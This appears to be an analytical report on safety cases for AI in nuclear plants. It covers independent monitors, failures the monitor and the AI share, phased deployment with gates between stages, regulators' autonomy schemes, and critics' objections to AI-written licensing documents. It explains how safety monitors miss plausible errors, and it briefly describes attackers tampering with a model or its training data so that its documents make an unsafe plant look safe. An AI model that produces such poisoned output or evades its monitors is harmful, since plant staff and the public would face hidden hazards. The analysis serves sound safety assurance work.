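Adelard's monitor architecture uses these checks to keep normal operation inside two regions. In the safe region, nothing the system does creates a hazard. In the effective region, the supplier has specified and tested the system and expects it to work well. A robot arm, for example, might be safe anywhere in its enclosure but effective only in good light. It can carry on without help after a small disturbance that leaves it in both regions, but the monitor should intervene if the lights fail or the arm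 approaches something it must not touch. Adelard admits that the effective region has no neat boundary, because a model can fail on isolated inputs well inside it.

The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose an arm moves at one metre per second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to slow the arm steadily to a stop. The arm travels 35 centimetres in that time, so the monitor must start to react while the arm is at least that far from the obstacle.

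ONR and the Environment Agency want the system to enter a safe state automatically and then give the operator enough time to decide what to do. A person will usually have to take over because, as Adelard notes, a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the AI's job. But some processes have no obvious safe state. A robot arm can often stop, while the pumps that cool a spent fuel pond have to keep running unless other pumps take over. Participants in the sandbox said the glovebox project would have to establish that a safe state exists.

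### The robotic glovebox

In the glovebox proposal, a robot would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle. In one version, a person would operate the arms remotely, and the AI would apply force through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI would carry out whole tasks while a person supervised from a distance. The main hazards were a leak of radioactive material and harm to the operator.

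A robot arm could break the wall of an ordinary glovebox by hitting it too hard. To keep the ordinary glovebox, the owner would have to show that the AI will never drive the arm into the wall with too much force, which no practical amount of testing could show. The participants concluded that the key change for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment built to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault.

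This part of the safety case then no longer depends on the AI. The greatest force the arm can exert depends on factors such as its motors, speed and tool. Mechanical engineers can calculate or measure that force without knowing anything about the model, then design the wall to resist it with a margin. The participants also considered weaker arms and designs in which an arm could not hit the containment at all. Conventional equipment could check each movement separately, which would be simpler than checking the arm's position in the whole enclosure.

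A stronger wall would not protect against every hazard. Participants asked whether the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons. Either could make an accidental chain reaction more likely, even if the arm never touched the wall. The robot might also create more dust or waste than a technician would, so the group suggested systems to detect this. ONR and the Environment Agency accept that some protective measures would be difficult to add to existing plants, probably including much stronger containment.

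CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that the risk of the AI damaging a glovebox's containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid. They also advise designers to plan for recovery after a failure. If technicians have to retrieve a broken robot by hand, they may receive some of the dose it was meant to spare them.

### What the monitor has to prove

Suppose an AI acts 100 times a year, and a monitor checks every action but misses one dangerous output in 1,000. If the AI's probability of failure is 1, the expected number of dangerous events is

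100 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. If the AI fails once in 100 actions, independently of the monitor, the number is

100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year,

or one every 1,000 years.

By assuming failure, the owner gives up a factor of 100 and may have to recover it elsewhere. To get back to 0.001 a year on its own, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous output in 100,000. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 tests with no misses, compared with about 3,000 for the original monitor. That miss rate is also ten times lower than the best figure ONR thinks anyone can support for a single computer-based system. The owner would probably need a second safeguard of a different kind, such as a physical barrier.

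The burden of proof therefore moves from the AI to the equipment around it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that, under IEC 61508, developers can treat the AI as having no safety role if the monitor is sufficiently independent. They must then build the monitor to the safety integrity level they first assigned to the AI.

This exchange is worthwhile if the monitor is much simpler than the AI. Engineers can fully specify and test a device that compares a force with a limit. But a monitor that has to recognise objects in a video is almost as hard to justify as the AI it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the position that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by machine learning. A monitor that needs such a model has the same problem.

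### Failures that the AI and the monitor share

The figure of 0.001 a year depends on the AI and the monitor failing independently. Suppose they use the same camera, and it fogs up on one occasion in 1,000. If fogging always makes the AI commit a dangerous mistake and the monitor miss it, there will be 0.1 dangerous events a year, however well the AI performs when the camera is clear.

This is the same figure as for an AI that always fails. A dangerous event can happen only when the monitor can't catch the AI's error, so dangerous events can't be more frequent than those occasions. Assuming failure covers the case where the AI goes wrong on every one of them. The owner gets a worse figure but doesn't have to prove independence, which is probably the best technical argument for setting the probability to 1.

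It does not cover every kind of dependence. For example, a mistake by the AI could make a robot arm stir up dust that blocks the monitor's camera, leaving the monitor less reliable than it was in testing. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* therefore calls for a thorough analysis of failures that spread from one part to the other and failures with a common cause.

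Designers can reduce these problems by using different sensors or methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of comparing a distance measured by laser with one measured by a pair of cameras. ONR and the Environment Agency also suggest using a conventional system, a different AI, a computer model of the equipment, or several models whose outputs are put to a vote.

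One option from the sandbox was two-out-of-four voting, in which the system acts if at least two of four models raise an alarm. Suppose each model misses one defect in ten. If the misses were independent, the group would miss 37 defects in 10,000. But if 2 per cent of defects are too faint for any model to find, the group will miss at least 200 in 10,000.

### Plausible errors and Adelard's risk table

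A monitor can easily reject an impossible output, such as a negative pressure where none can exist, but a plausible wrong output is much harder to reject. If a model that inspects weld radiographs misses a faint crack, its output looks the same as it does for a sound weld. If a simple device could tell the two welds apart, it would probably be used instead of the model.

A monitor can also look more reliable than it is if its tests leave out plausible errors, and assuming that the AI always fails does not correct for this. Suppose the monitor in the worked example misses one crude error in 1,000 but half of all plausible ones, and its developers tested it only on crude errors. If one in ten of the AI's dangerous outputs is plausible, the monitor will miss about one in 20 overall. With the AI's failure probability set to 1, there would be about five dangerous events a year instead of the 0.1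 calculated from the test results.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates AI systems on how detectable their failures are, as well as on how much they affect safety functions. It calls a failure detectable if conventional monitors can easily catch it or a person would find it obvious, so that somebody would probably notice it at once or soon afterwards. A failure is undetectable if it takes in-depth human analysis to find or looks just like a correct answer, so that it would probably stay hidden until it began to affect other plant systems.

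| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings indicate how severe the risk is and how much the owner needs to trust the system. They do not depend on how often the AI fails, because Adelard thinks the failure rate may be hard to determine and may change when developers retrain the model. The table therefore fits well with the assumption that the AI will fail, although its ratings are expert judgements, not based on failure data.

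The medium rating for detectable failures in safety-critical work seems reasonable only if a person or system can act on the detection in time. Detecting a wrong movement after the arm has hit a vessel is of little use. Adelard lists the ability to control a failure and recover from it as a separate risk factor, so an owner should not read the table on its own.

Plausible errors are a particular problem when the AI has to detect something. If the weld model's probability of failure is taken to be 1, the safety case has to assume it misses every bad weld. A radiographer would then need to check every image, which removes most of the reason for having the model. The factory could still use it as an extra check after the radiographer. If it missed a defect there, the factory would be no worse off than without the model, as long as the radiographer stayed just as careful. ONR found that in some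 proposals in its 2025–26 sandbox, other steps in the work already partly compensated for the AI's possible failures.

### Needless shutdowns

A monitor could prevent every dangerous action by never letting the AI act, so assessors also have to measure how much useful work it stops. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this. Safety gain is the improvement the monitor brings, residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model, and availability cost is the useful operation lost.

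*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to an AI that uses camera images to help land an aircraft. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202. Combining a monitor for the operating domain with one for images unlike the training data reduced it to 0.127, with an availability cost of 0.275. The monitors therefore removed a little over a third of the hazard but interrupted a good deal of useful operation.

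The monitor for unusual images caused much of that problem. It was good at rejecting images spoiled by fog or noise, but it also rejected those the AI could have interpreted correctly. A monitor aimed more closely at the AI's own errors intervened less often, but adding it to the first monitor barely improved safety on the spoiled images.

These results may be too pessimistic for a nuclear plant, where engineers can often control the lighting and measure quantities such as force directly. But needless interventions matter there too. A monitor that checks a process once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year, so even one false alarm per 100,000 checks would stop the process about five times a year.

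Five stops may be only a nuisance for a robot arm, but five reactor shutdowns place repeated demands on other safety equipment. Adelard says that frequent needless trips could cancel the benefit of an AI added to detect faults earlier, even if the existing protection still works when the AI misses something. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer trips but miss more dangerous outputs, so the owner has to choose a balance and justify it.

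### Why use AI if engineers can specify what is safe

All these safeguards raise the question of whether the AI is needed, because engineers who can describe safe behaviour well enough to build a monitor might be able to program the whole job conventionally.

But a safe output isn't necessarily the best one. Engineers may know that every cooling flow within a range is safe without knowing which flow uses the least energy in current conditions. An AI can look for that flow while a conventional limit keeps the flow within the safe range.

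Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. An AI might propose hundreds of designs for a component, and conventional software could calculate the stresses in each one. If the software can identify the good designs, it hardly matters that most proposals are bad. Adelard suggests that a robot's planned movements could likewise be tested on a computer model before the robot carries them out. This approach is convincing for design and planning, where there is time to check, but it makes the safety case depend on the accuracy of the computer model.

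This view is less convincing where the AI has to interpret something that no conventional system can check. Designers can restrict the AI until its behaviour is easy to monitor, but they may lose most of the benefit. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that in some applications conventional equipment could not prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that using AI could be very hard to justify if those consequences were very serious.

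ONR reported in April 2026 that research had not yet found suitable ways to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences. It also saw signs that good architecture could make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. So far, support for this comes mainly from engineering arguments and workshops, and there is very little experience of such systems in nuclear service.

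If the AI is assumed to fail, the owner also gets no credit for experience. After ten years of correct outputs, the AI's probability of failure in the safety case would still be 1, and the owner would still need the same monitors and barriers. ONR and the Environment Agency probably did not intend this to be permanent, because the advice from the same sandbox was that operators should deploy AI in phases to build confidence.

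## The view that trust should be earned in stages

Phased deployment uses an AI's record as evidence that it can be trusted. The operator starts the AI in a job where mistakes do little harm, measures how well it performs, and gives it a larger role if the results are good enough.

The main attraction of earning trust in stages is that some evidence comes only from real use. Testers struggle to reproduce the operational profile, especially for images, but a model connected to the plant's own cameras receives real inputs in their real proportions, including images from dirty lenses. To show that a risk is ALARP, an operator also has to compare AI with the alternatives, and ONR notes that there is often little real-world data for this because AI is so new. It is hard to see how that data could start to accumulate if every operator waited for it before using AI.

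A small first deployment can still have all the monitors and barriers that a safety case would need if the AI always failed. ONR thinks it prudent to begin with strict controls when the reliability of an AI component is very uncertain, and to relax them where experience shows that they are unnecessarily onerous. The disagreement is over whether a good record can ever justify removing some of the monitors and barriers.

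### Four ways to extend a role

ONR and the Environment Agency list four aspects of an AI application that affect its risk: its level of authority, the significance of a failure, whether it keeps learning, and its complexity. An operator can keep any of these low at the start and raise it later.

The level of authority is what the AI is allowed to do. At the lowest level, people use its output as one input to their own decision. At a higher level, the AI makes decisions that a person checks. At the highest level, it decides and acts without being checked.

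The safety significance of an AI system depends on the component it is used on. In a workshop on structural integrity (whether vessels, pipes and similar structures will hold), participants thought operators could use machine learning fairly freely on components of low safety significance, partly to prove the concept. On more significant components, it might help engineers refine their safety margins, as long as they treated the uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant components, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument in a safety case, although it might show how conservative the existing margins are.

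If a model keeps learning in service, part of its track record comes from earlier versions. Participants in the 2023 sandbox recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification. They thought a continuously learning system could serve as an aid with no safety role but would be very hard to justify for anything more. It might also conflict with the site licence conditions on modifying plant and on operating instructions. A system's role in safety work therefore probably should not grow to include continuous learning.

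Complexity includes the variety of inputs and the number of things the AI can affect. Adelard distinguishes an AI with limited control from a fully autonomous one. The first might move a single actuator or change one setting within a fixed limit, while the second plans long sequences of actions across several connected systems. Both act without waiting for permission, but engineers can list what the limited one might do.

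It is safer to increase a model's access and autonomy one at a time. If an operator connects a model to new sensors and stops checking its decisions in the same week, they may miss a change in its performance.

### An inspection model in four configurations

Inspectors look for defects in plant structures before the defects grow large enough to cause a failure. For the 2023 sandbox's inspection proposal, ONR and the Environment Agency drew four possible arrangements of people and AI, which an operator could use as successive stages. Another suggestion from the sandbox was parallel running, in which the AI's outputs are compared with those of a static model, a benchmark or a different AI. The comparison reveals different things at different stages.

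At the starting point, without AI, people inspect the component and write a report, automatic equipment inspects it too, and a panel of experts considers the results and decides what to do. The operator could run a model in the background without showing the panel its output, so that neither could influence the other. This would show how often the model's output differs from the panel's judgement and whether the model performs poorly on real plant data. Engineers could then re-inspect the disputed components to find out which was right.

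Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may have missed the same defect. Suppose the people find 90 defects and the model finds 85, and 80 of these are the same. Together they have found 95. If they miss defects independently, the total number is about

90 × 85 / 80 = 95.6,

so probably no more than one defect has escaped both. But if the component has another ten defects that are too faint for either to see, all these counts stay the same.

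In the next stage, the model reads the inspection report and gives its output to the panel, which still makes the decision. Participants suggested that one member of the panel could represent the AI in the discussion. Comparing the model's output with the panel's decision is less useful at this stage, because the model may have influenced the panel. The operator could avoid most of this problem by having the panel write down a provisional decision before it sees the output.

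A frozen copy of the old model also becomes useful once the operator starts to update the one in service. Suppose the updated model flags more components than the old one did a year ago. The operator can run the frozen copy on the new data. If the copy also flags more components than it used to, the plant or the inspection equipment has probably changed. If it flags as many as before, the update is the likely cause. The operator can also run the frozen copy on a benchmark of stored cases. Its answers should normally stay the same, so if they change, engineers should suspect the computer or software that runs it.

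Benchmarks can also go out of date. Participants pointed out that attitudes to defects change over time, citing defects in graphite, which forms the core of some British reactors. A model might match a benchmark perfectly and still apply a standard that engineers have abandoned.

In the third arrangement, the model's decisions bypass the panel, although people can review them. This is a much bigger step. An advisory model that wrongly recommends an inspection wastes time and may expose an inspector to radiation needlessly. But if a model in this supervisory role decides that a component needs no inspection, nobody inspects it. Skipping inspections could spare inspectors a lot of radiation, but if the model is wrong, there will be no inspection report to show the mistake.

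Parallel running now costs extra, because the operator has to pay to keep the old method going. A cheaper option is to inspect a random sample of the components the model cleared. Suppose the model cleared 2,000 components, ten of which have serious defects, and inspectors check 5 per cent of the 2,000. The chance that the sample includes none of the ten is about 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of the components, which would use up much of the saving.

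In the last arrangement, sensors monitor the component continuously and the model makes decisions that nobody reviews. A panel could not keep up, so the comparison must also be automatic. Comparison with a frozen model would show when an updated or continuously learning model had moved away from the behaviour that people approved. Comparison with a model of a different design would reveal disagreements, but not which model is right. Neither comparison would expose an error that both models make.

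Participants accepted that failures might be hard to identify even with these comparisons. They expected human experts to keep making the most significant decisions at first, and would initially let AI make its own decisions only where safety, security and the environment were not at stake.

Treating the four arrangements as a simple ladder is a problem because the model's inputs change along with its authority. When it advises the panel, it reads a report on an inspection that people carried out. When it bypasses the panel, it works from automatic inspection data, and in the final arrangement it works from continuous monitoring. ONR and the Environment Agency advise operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate for a new phase unless they can demonstrate otherwise. A good record with written reports would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model will handle a stream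 of sensor readings. The operator could reduce this problem by running the model in the background on the next stage's data before giving it more authority.

### Three published schemes

In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out five levels, which its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* describes as "notional".

| Level | What the AI does | Could it affect plant safety, security or control? |
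|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | Nothing | No |
| 1: insight | Assists human decisions, for example with operational guidance | No |
| 2: collaboration | Makes recommendations that a person vets and carries out | Yes |
| 3: operation | Makes decisions and operates equipment under human oversight | Yes |
| 4: fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without human intervention | Yes |

The ladder is easy to understand, but it combines authority with safety significance. A system that moves from level 1 to level 2 gains a little authority and also begins to matter for safety. An autonomous robot that sweeps an office floor has no obvious level, because it acts alone but could not affect the plant. Level 4 also includes adaptation, although an operator could run an autonomous system with a frozen model.

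The NRC said that higher levels of autonomy might need greater regulatory scrutiny, and it planned to work out suitable requirements for different levels. In September 2025 it released another AI plan, on how the agency will meet federal requirements for the government's use of AI. In September 2026 it held a public workshop on progress with regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the nuclear sector, and on the agency's own uses of AI.

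The 2024 chart from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC puts the AI's authority and the significance of a failure on separate axes, making four regions. Operators may have the most flexibility where both are low. Where the AI is more autonomous but a failure would matter little, people have less time to step in, and the operator has to maintain the model so that its performance does not degrade. Where a failure would matter a great deal but people still make the decisions, they have time to check the output. An AI that helps design or maintain safety systems might belong here. Its output needs a robust checking process, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. AI-optimised control and protection are in the fourth region, where authority and significance are both high.

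An operator could expand the AI's role on this chart either by giving it more authority over equipment that is unimportant to safety, or by giving it work that matters more to safety under close supervision. The regulators do not recommend either. Participants in the 2023 sandbox leaned towards increasing authority first, with the AI moving from an advisory to a supervisory role while operators gained experience on systems of no safety significance. The aim of ONR's second sandbox was to increase authority and safety significance together, gradually.

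Letting an AI run unimportant equipment alone shows the operator what it does when nobody corrects it, but only on that equipment. Having it assist experts with important work tests it on the work that matters, although the experts catch some of its mistakes before they have any effect. For inspection, supervised work on the important components seems more informative, since defects in ordinary pipework may look quite unlike those in a reactor vessel. The operator may learn more about a robot arm by watching it work alone on harmless material.

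The three regulators say the chart does not specify how to quantify risk. They also warn that if one of them accepts an AI system, the others may still want their own assessment, so a company cannot assume that a system approved for the next stage in one country will be approved in another.

Adelard sorts systems into four classes in its 2026 route map, and suggests that the industry deploy the simpler and less critical ones first.

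| Class of system | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | A model that predicts when parts need maintenance |
| Safety-related risk that the rest of the system can limit | An AI that can trip a process, with a conventional system or an operator as backup |
| Some safety-related risk that is difficult to limit | An autonomous system with a safe state, whose decisions a simpler rule-based program checks |
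| Safety-critical, but tightly constrained | No application named; one possible constraint is to forbid full autonomy without effective human supervision |

These classes depend partly on the surrounding system, which the NRC's levels and the three regulators' chart mostly leave out. Two models with the same authority and possible consequences can belong in different classes if a monitor can catch the mistakes of only one of them. Adelard cautions against treating the difficulty of assurance as a set of fixed levels, because that difficulty depends on the type of AI and may change quickly as research advances. It also warns that a purely advisory system could pose a high risk if it misled operators during critical work.

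Separately from the four classes, the route map sets out a national programme of research and regulation in three overlapping phases. The first lasts one to two years and is for identifying gaps and challenges. The second, from year one to year five, deals with the practical problems of the first AI systems, which regulators would accept for low-integrity uses. In the third, from year three to year ten, critical systems such as AI in control rooms would become justifiable.

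Adelard drew up the original route map in 2021. In March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase. It expects the pace to depend on how much the industry wants AI and how quickly researchers can work, so the dates are closer to rough ambitions than a timetable.

People use "phased deployment" for two different processes. In the inspection example, a single system gains authority. In Adelard's scheme, the industry moves on to harder systems, and the maintenance model never becomes a trip system. The industry can learn a lot this way about data, procedures and safety cases, but the maintenance model's record is almost no evidence that a different model will trip a process correctly.

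### What a gate between stages needs

A gate is the point at which someone decides whether an AI may move to the next stage. The operator should base this decision on the number of cases that could have exposed a failure, rather than on time in service. A year without a known mistake means little if only three defects turned up that year.

The two British sandboxes produced suggestions for much of the other evidence. ONR and the Environment Agency call for a hazard analysis of each way of deploying the AI, since a mistake may be harmless when the AI gives advice but dangerous when it makes the decision. They want users to know how the system fails and to be able to recognise a failure. They also suggest a benchmark that tests performance at the extremes of the operating conditions. ONR adds that operators could measure false alarm and missed detection rates during trials or early operation,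 provided the system fails safely.

For the inspection model, a gate between advising the panel and clearing components might look like this:

- The model has run in the background on automatic inspection data, with no changes during that time.
- It has found at least 90 per cent of confirmed defects, with 95 per cent confidence, for example by finding 29 out of 29.
- Engineers have explained every serious disagreement between the model and the panel.
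- Inspectors will continue to check an agreed random sample of the components that the model clears.

The numbers are illustrative. Ninety per cent roughly matches the performance of the existing human inspectors, and an operator that plans to remove other checks would need a higher figure. A single plant might take many years to find 29 real defects. The operator would then have to pool data with other plants or use artificial defects, and argue that these defects are similar enough to its own.

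The operator should set the thresholds before the stage begins. Otherwise it may be tempted to promote the model after a lucky run, or to decide after a miss that the defect was too unusual to count.

ONR is fairly clear that the licence holder, which is accountable for safety, decides whether the AI has passed. But ONR expects several checks, including independent oversight within the company, external assessment and peer review, so the team that developed the AI should not be the only judge. The regulator would presumably become involved when the AI's new role changes the safety case significantly, as with other modifications to a plant.

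Operators must also be able to move a model back through a gate, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply after retraining or drift (a gradual change in the inputs, equipment or environment). ONR advises operators to assess how much each change affects the system, and does not think every change requires complete revalidation. It would be sensible to return the model to its previous stage during the assessment, especially if nobody reviews its decisions.

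The three regulators' joint paper raises the question of how control can return to an AI after a person has taken over, and mentions moving functions back from the AI to people if monitoring reveals problems with safety culture. Both are possible only if the people can still do the work. If the inspection panel broke up two years ago and its members have retired, the operator cannot simply return the model to an advisory role. An operator therefore has to keep enough skilled people to run the previous stage, and count their cost against the savings from the AI.

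None of these documents sets measurable criteria for giving an AI system a larger role. The NRC's table defines its levels but not what would justify moving between them. The regulators' chart and Adelard's route map set no thresholds either. The sandboxes describe useful evidence but do not specify how much is enough. The weld project's detection target comes closest, but it is a performance requirement for one job, and meeting it would not automatically justify giving the model a larger role.

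The lack of a threshold is understandable, because no single one could suit both a maintenance model and a robot arm, and regulators have little experience on which to base one. Standards may not help soon, because Nuclear Engineering International lists periodic testing, monitoring and reporting among the gaps in how existing regulatory guides cover AI.

But this is still the weakest part of the case for phasing. Without criteria for moving between stages, an AI can gain authority because nothing has obviously gone wrong and people have become used to it. Participants in the 2023 sandbox seem to have been aware of this, since the record of one discussion mentions "creeping use of AI". Regulators could prevent it without a universal threshold by requiring each operator to write down its own criteria before the first stage, including those for moving back.

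### Three kinds of improvement

Experience can improve the AI, the competence of the people around it, and people's knowledge of how reliable it is. Supporters of phased deployment sometimes fail to distinguish these improvements, although progress in one can undo progress in another.

An operator can learn more about how reliable a model is by checking its results on more cases, even if the model itself does not change. If the operator expected it to miss 5 per cent of defects and finds that it misses 15 per cent, the trial has been useful, and the right decision may be to keep the model at its current stage or withdraw it.

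The AI improves when developers retrain it on what it has encountered in service. This may be very valuable, because service will include cases that nobody thought of. But the retrained model has to build a new record. Suppose a model handles 500 cases with ten mistakes, and the developers retrain it on all 500. It may then get every one right, but this proves little, because it has seen the answers. The developers could instead set aside 200 cases for testing, but that would leave only 300 for training.

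Adelard's research plan includes using operating experience both to fine-tune AI components and to support claims about them. An operator can do both, but needs to keep them separate. In one idea noted during the glovebox discussions, the AI would first learn from a human operator, then work under that person's supervision, and finally work autonomously within limits that do not depend on AI. Most of the learning would belong in the first stage. If developers keep changing the model during the supervised stage, they should freeze it and collect a new operating record before it works alone.

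Competence improves when operators learn what the model is good at, where it fails and when to overrule it. ONR and the Environment Agency expect much of the AI expertise to come from outside the nuclear sector at first. ONR says both operators and regulators need to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of the specific application. Operators' experience remains more useful than a reliability record when a model is replaced, because a team that has learned to question one inspection model will probably be better at questioning the next.

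Users' attitudes may change along with the AI's competence. Participants in the 2023 sandbox wanted users to begin in a "spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI's output. They thought an operator might later have to justify overruling it. This change would give the AI more authority even if its official role stayed the same, so the change should probably have its own gate. Adelard warns that people can also come to trust an AI because it did well on easy cases, and then rely on it for hard ones.

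More skilled reviewers can also make the AI look better than it is. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of defects, and an experienced panel catches four out of five of those misses. Together they miss only 2 per cent, and the operator might conclude from this that the model is ready to decide alone. Without the panel, the miss rate would be 10 per cent. To avoid this mistake, the operator has to record at every stage what the model would have done without help, as well as what the plant actually did.

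## The view that AI should stay out of safety work

Some of the sharpest critics of AI in the nuclear industry think that safety documents are the wrong place to start using it. Phased deployment needs to start where mistakes do little harm, and paperwork seems to fit because a language model that drafts documents can't open a valve or misread a weld. Adelard lists chat-style language models that "analyse" or "generate" safety documents among the systems that pose minimal safety risk.

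*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) makes the most detailed case for keeping AI out of safety work. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. Khlaaf is the institute's head AI scientist. Guerra specialises in safety cases and published a paper on them with Bloomfield in 2004, so the dispute is partly among people who build safety cases.

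### Licensing documents as safety work

Microsoft describes licensing as the biggest bottleneck for new nuclear projects. It is working with Lloyd's Register to analyse past licensing documents with OpenAI's models, so that engineers can draft new ones faster. The reactor company Westinghouse has trained its own model for licensing support.

Guerra and Khlaaf reply that licensing exists to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, rather than to produce documents. To write a safety case, engineers have to look for hazards, compare designs and work out what would stop each fault from getting worse. The document records what they learned. ONR's principles likewise require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of hazards through a systematic assessment.

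Suppose an engineer is writing about a loss of cooling in a spent fuel pond. To estimate how much time operators would have to restore cooling, the engineer must find out how much heat the fuel gives off and how much water the pond holds. While doing this, the engineer may notice that the backup pump uses the same power supply as the main one. A language model might instead write an accurate paragraph based on the safety case for a similar pond. The regulator would receive much the same text, but nobody would have noticed the shared power supply.

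Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise the example prompts in Microsoft's proposal. One asks a model to describe an image from a licence renewal application, and another asks it to adapt a table of permits for a project in Pennsylvania. They say that nobody who needed help to understand such basic material would be qualified to work on a licence. This is a fair criticism of the demonstration, although an expert might want the adapted table just to save time.

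Design decisions can contribute to accidents decades later. At Fukushima Daiichi, the height of the seawall, the position of the emergency generators and the design of the containment all made the accident worse, and designers had settled all three before construction began (Verma and Williams, 2025).

Adelard is closer to the critics than its list suggests. It warns that AI used in design could significantly affect a plant's operation if nobody checks the output. It also expects "generalised AI tools" to become justifiable only in the last phase of its research programme. That is hard to reconcile with placing chat-style language models in the class that the industry should deploy first.

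### The evidence about language models

Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions. In a medical study, small changes to the wording of questions reduced models' accuracy by up to 38 per cent. Guerra and Khlaaf contrast these results with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability that they say people expect of nuclear systems.

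These accuracy figures are now weak evidence because they come from models of 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The comparison also confuses the reliability required of equipment with the accuracy required of a draft. A protection system that works 99 per cent of the time fails once in 100 demands, which is too often for the upper part of ONR's Class 2. That limit is little guide to how accurate a first draft must be if engineers will check it.

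A review of research by Graydon and Lehman of NASA, also from 2025, has held up better. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, Graydon and Lehman found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write safety arguments or parts of them, and no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it. They also doubted that training a model on more safety documents would help much. A safety argument may be wrong for a reason that nobody has written down yet, and text that resembles old arguments is unlikely to reveal it. Better models may weaken this objection, but they do not supply the missing research on supervision.

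Guerra and Khlaaf think a sufficiently careful review would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. That trial is a good reason to measure whether AI saves time in nuclear licensing, but it is weak evidence about what the result would be, because it used early tools on a different kind of work.

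Critics also raise security objections that do not depend on how accurate the model is. An attacker could tamper with a model or its training data so that it produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. Licensing tools also need detailed plant data, some of which could help a country develop nuclear weapons. An operator could reduce the risk of a leak by running the model on isolated computers, but this would not help if someone had tampered with the model before it arrived.

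### Which uses the critics oppose

Guerra and Khlaaf oppose the use of generative AI, mainly large language models, to produce licensing documents and safety cases. They also warn that connecting generative AI to any safety-critical system opens new routes of attack on that system. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting.

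The argument about understanding is much weaker against a narrow model, such as the one that screens weld radiographs, because that model does not write the safety case and a radiographer can compare its answer with the image. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns more broadly that AI could introduce unexpected kinds of failure into reactor systems and erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers.

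A complete ban on generative AI in permitting would also cover tasks that need little understanding, such as finding every mention of a pump in 10,000 pages or checking that two chapters give the same flow rate. An engineer who uses a model for these tasks still has to decide what the results mean for safety. The argument supports banning AI from drafting the safety reasoning much better than it supports banning it from searching and checking. A case for banning these uses too would have to rest on security.

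### The most important structures

Some people who favour AI in other nuclear work would keep it away from the most critical functions. ONR, for example, has doubts about using machine learning as the main argument for the most safety-significant structures. ONR and the Environment Agency say that ONR's guidance encourages a deterministic approach for these structures, which means showing that the structure will hold under specified conditions, without relying on an estimate of how often it might fail.

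For a reactor pressure vessel, engineers might take the largest crack that an inspection could have missed, assume the worst expected pressure and temperature, and calculate whether the crack would grow. Another engineer can challenge each step of that calculation, which is harder to do with a trained model's prediction. Sandbox participants also thought it would be difficult to tell how conservative the model's output was. Developers have very few examples of failed vessels to train a model on.

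ONR thought AI and plant data might support the safety case more directly for less critical structures, where engineers already know the main ways a component degrades.

Adelard says the risks may make it infeasible to use AI in some safety-critical applications. A system can benefit from AI only if it can tolerate some wrong outputs, and some functions may be too important for that. Adelard does not name any applications where AI should never be used.

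### Authority that grows by habit

Even if the first use of AI is harmless, people may come to rely on it more than anyone intended. Suppose engineers check a model's first 100 drafts line by line and find few mistakes. They start to skim later drafts, so their manager allows less time for review, and the company does not replace a reviewer who retires. The model now has much more influence over the safety case, although nobody decided that it should. Because the operator has not changed any equipment, its procedure for approving plant modifications may never be triggered.

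Guerra and Khlaaf cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of what happens when safety discipline erodes. They use it to argue against weaker radiation rules, but the example also fits this worry about AI. Engineers had found damage to the booster seals after earlier flights, and managers came to accept the damage because those shuttles had returned safely. A long run of good AI drafts could make people complacent in the same way.

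Some officials openly want AI to take over much more of the work. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a presentation on AI-controlled nuclear plants in which an official named Bahran estimated that people would intervene in less than 5 per cent of normal operations. Khlaaf told 404 Media that this was more ambitious, and more dangerous, than previously advertised uses of AI. The presentation is evidence of where the technology might go, but critics can oppose a published plan more easily than habitual reliance on AI, which may have no written plan behind it.

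ONR's 2026 sandbox report contains a small example of how easily a person's role can shrink. In one description of the weld project, a radiographer reviews every image in which the AI finds an actionable defect, while in another the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. The difference may just be loose wording, but the two arrangements would need different safety cases.

The argument from creeping authority is so far a prediction based on how people behave, and its supporters have not shown that creeping authority has caused harm at a nuclear site. Formal gates between stages would not fully address the concern, because people can check the AI's work less while it officially stays at the same stage. An operator could treat any cut in review as a plant modification that needs its own justification, but would first have to notice the cut.

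### Expert review and separation from the controls

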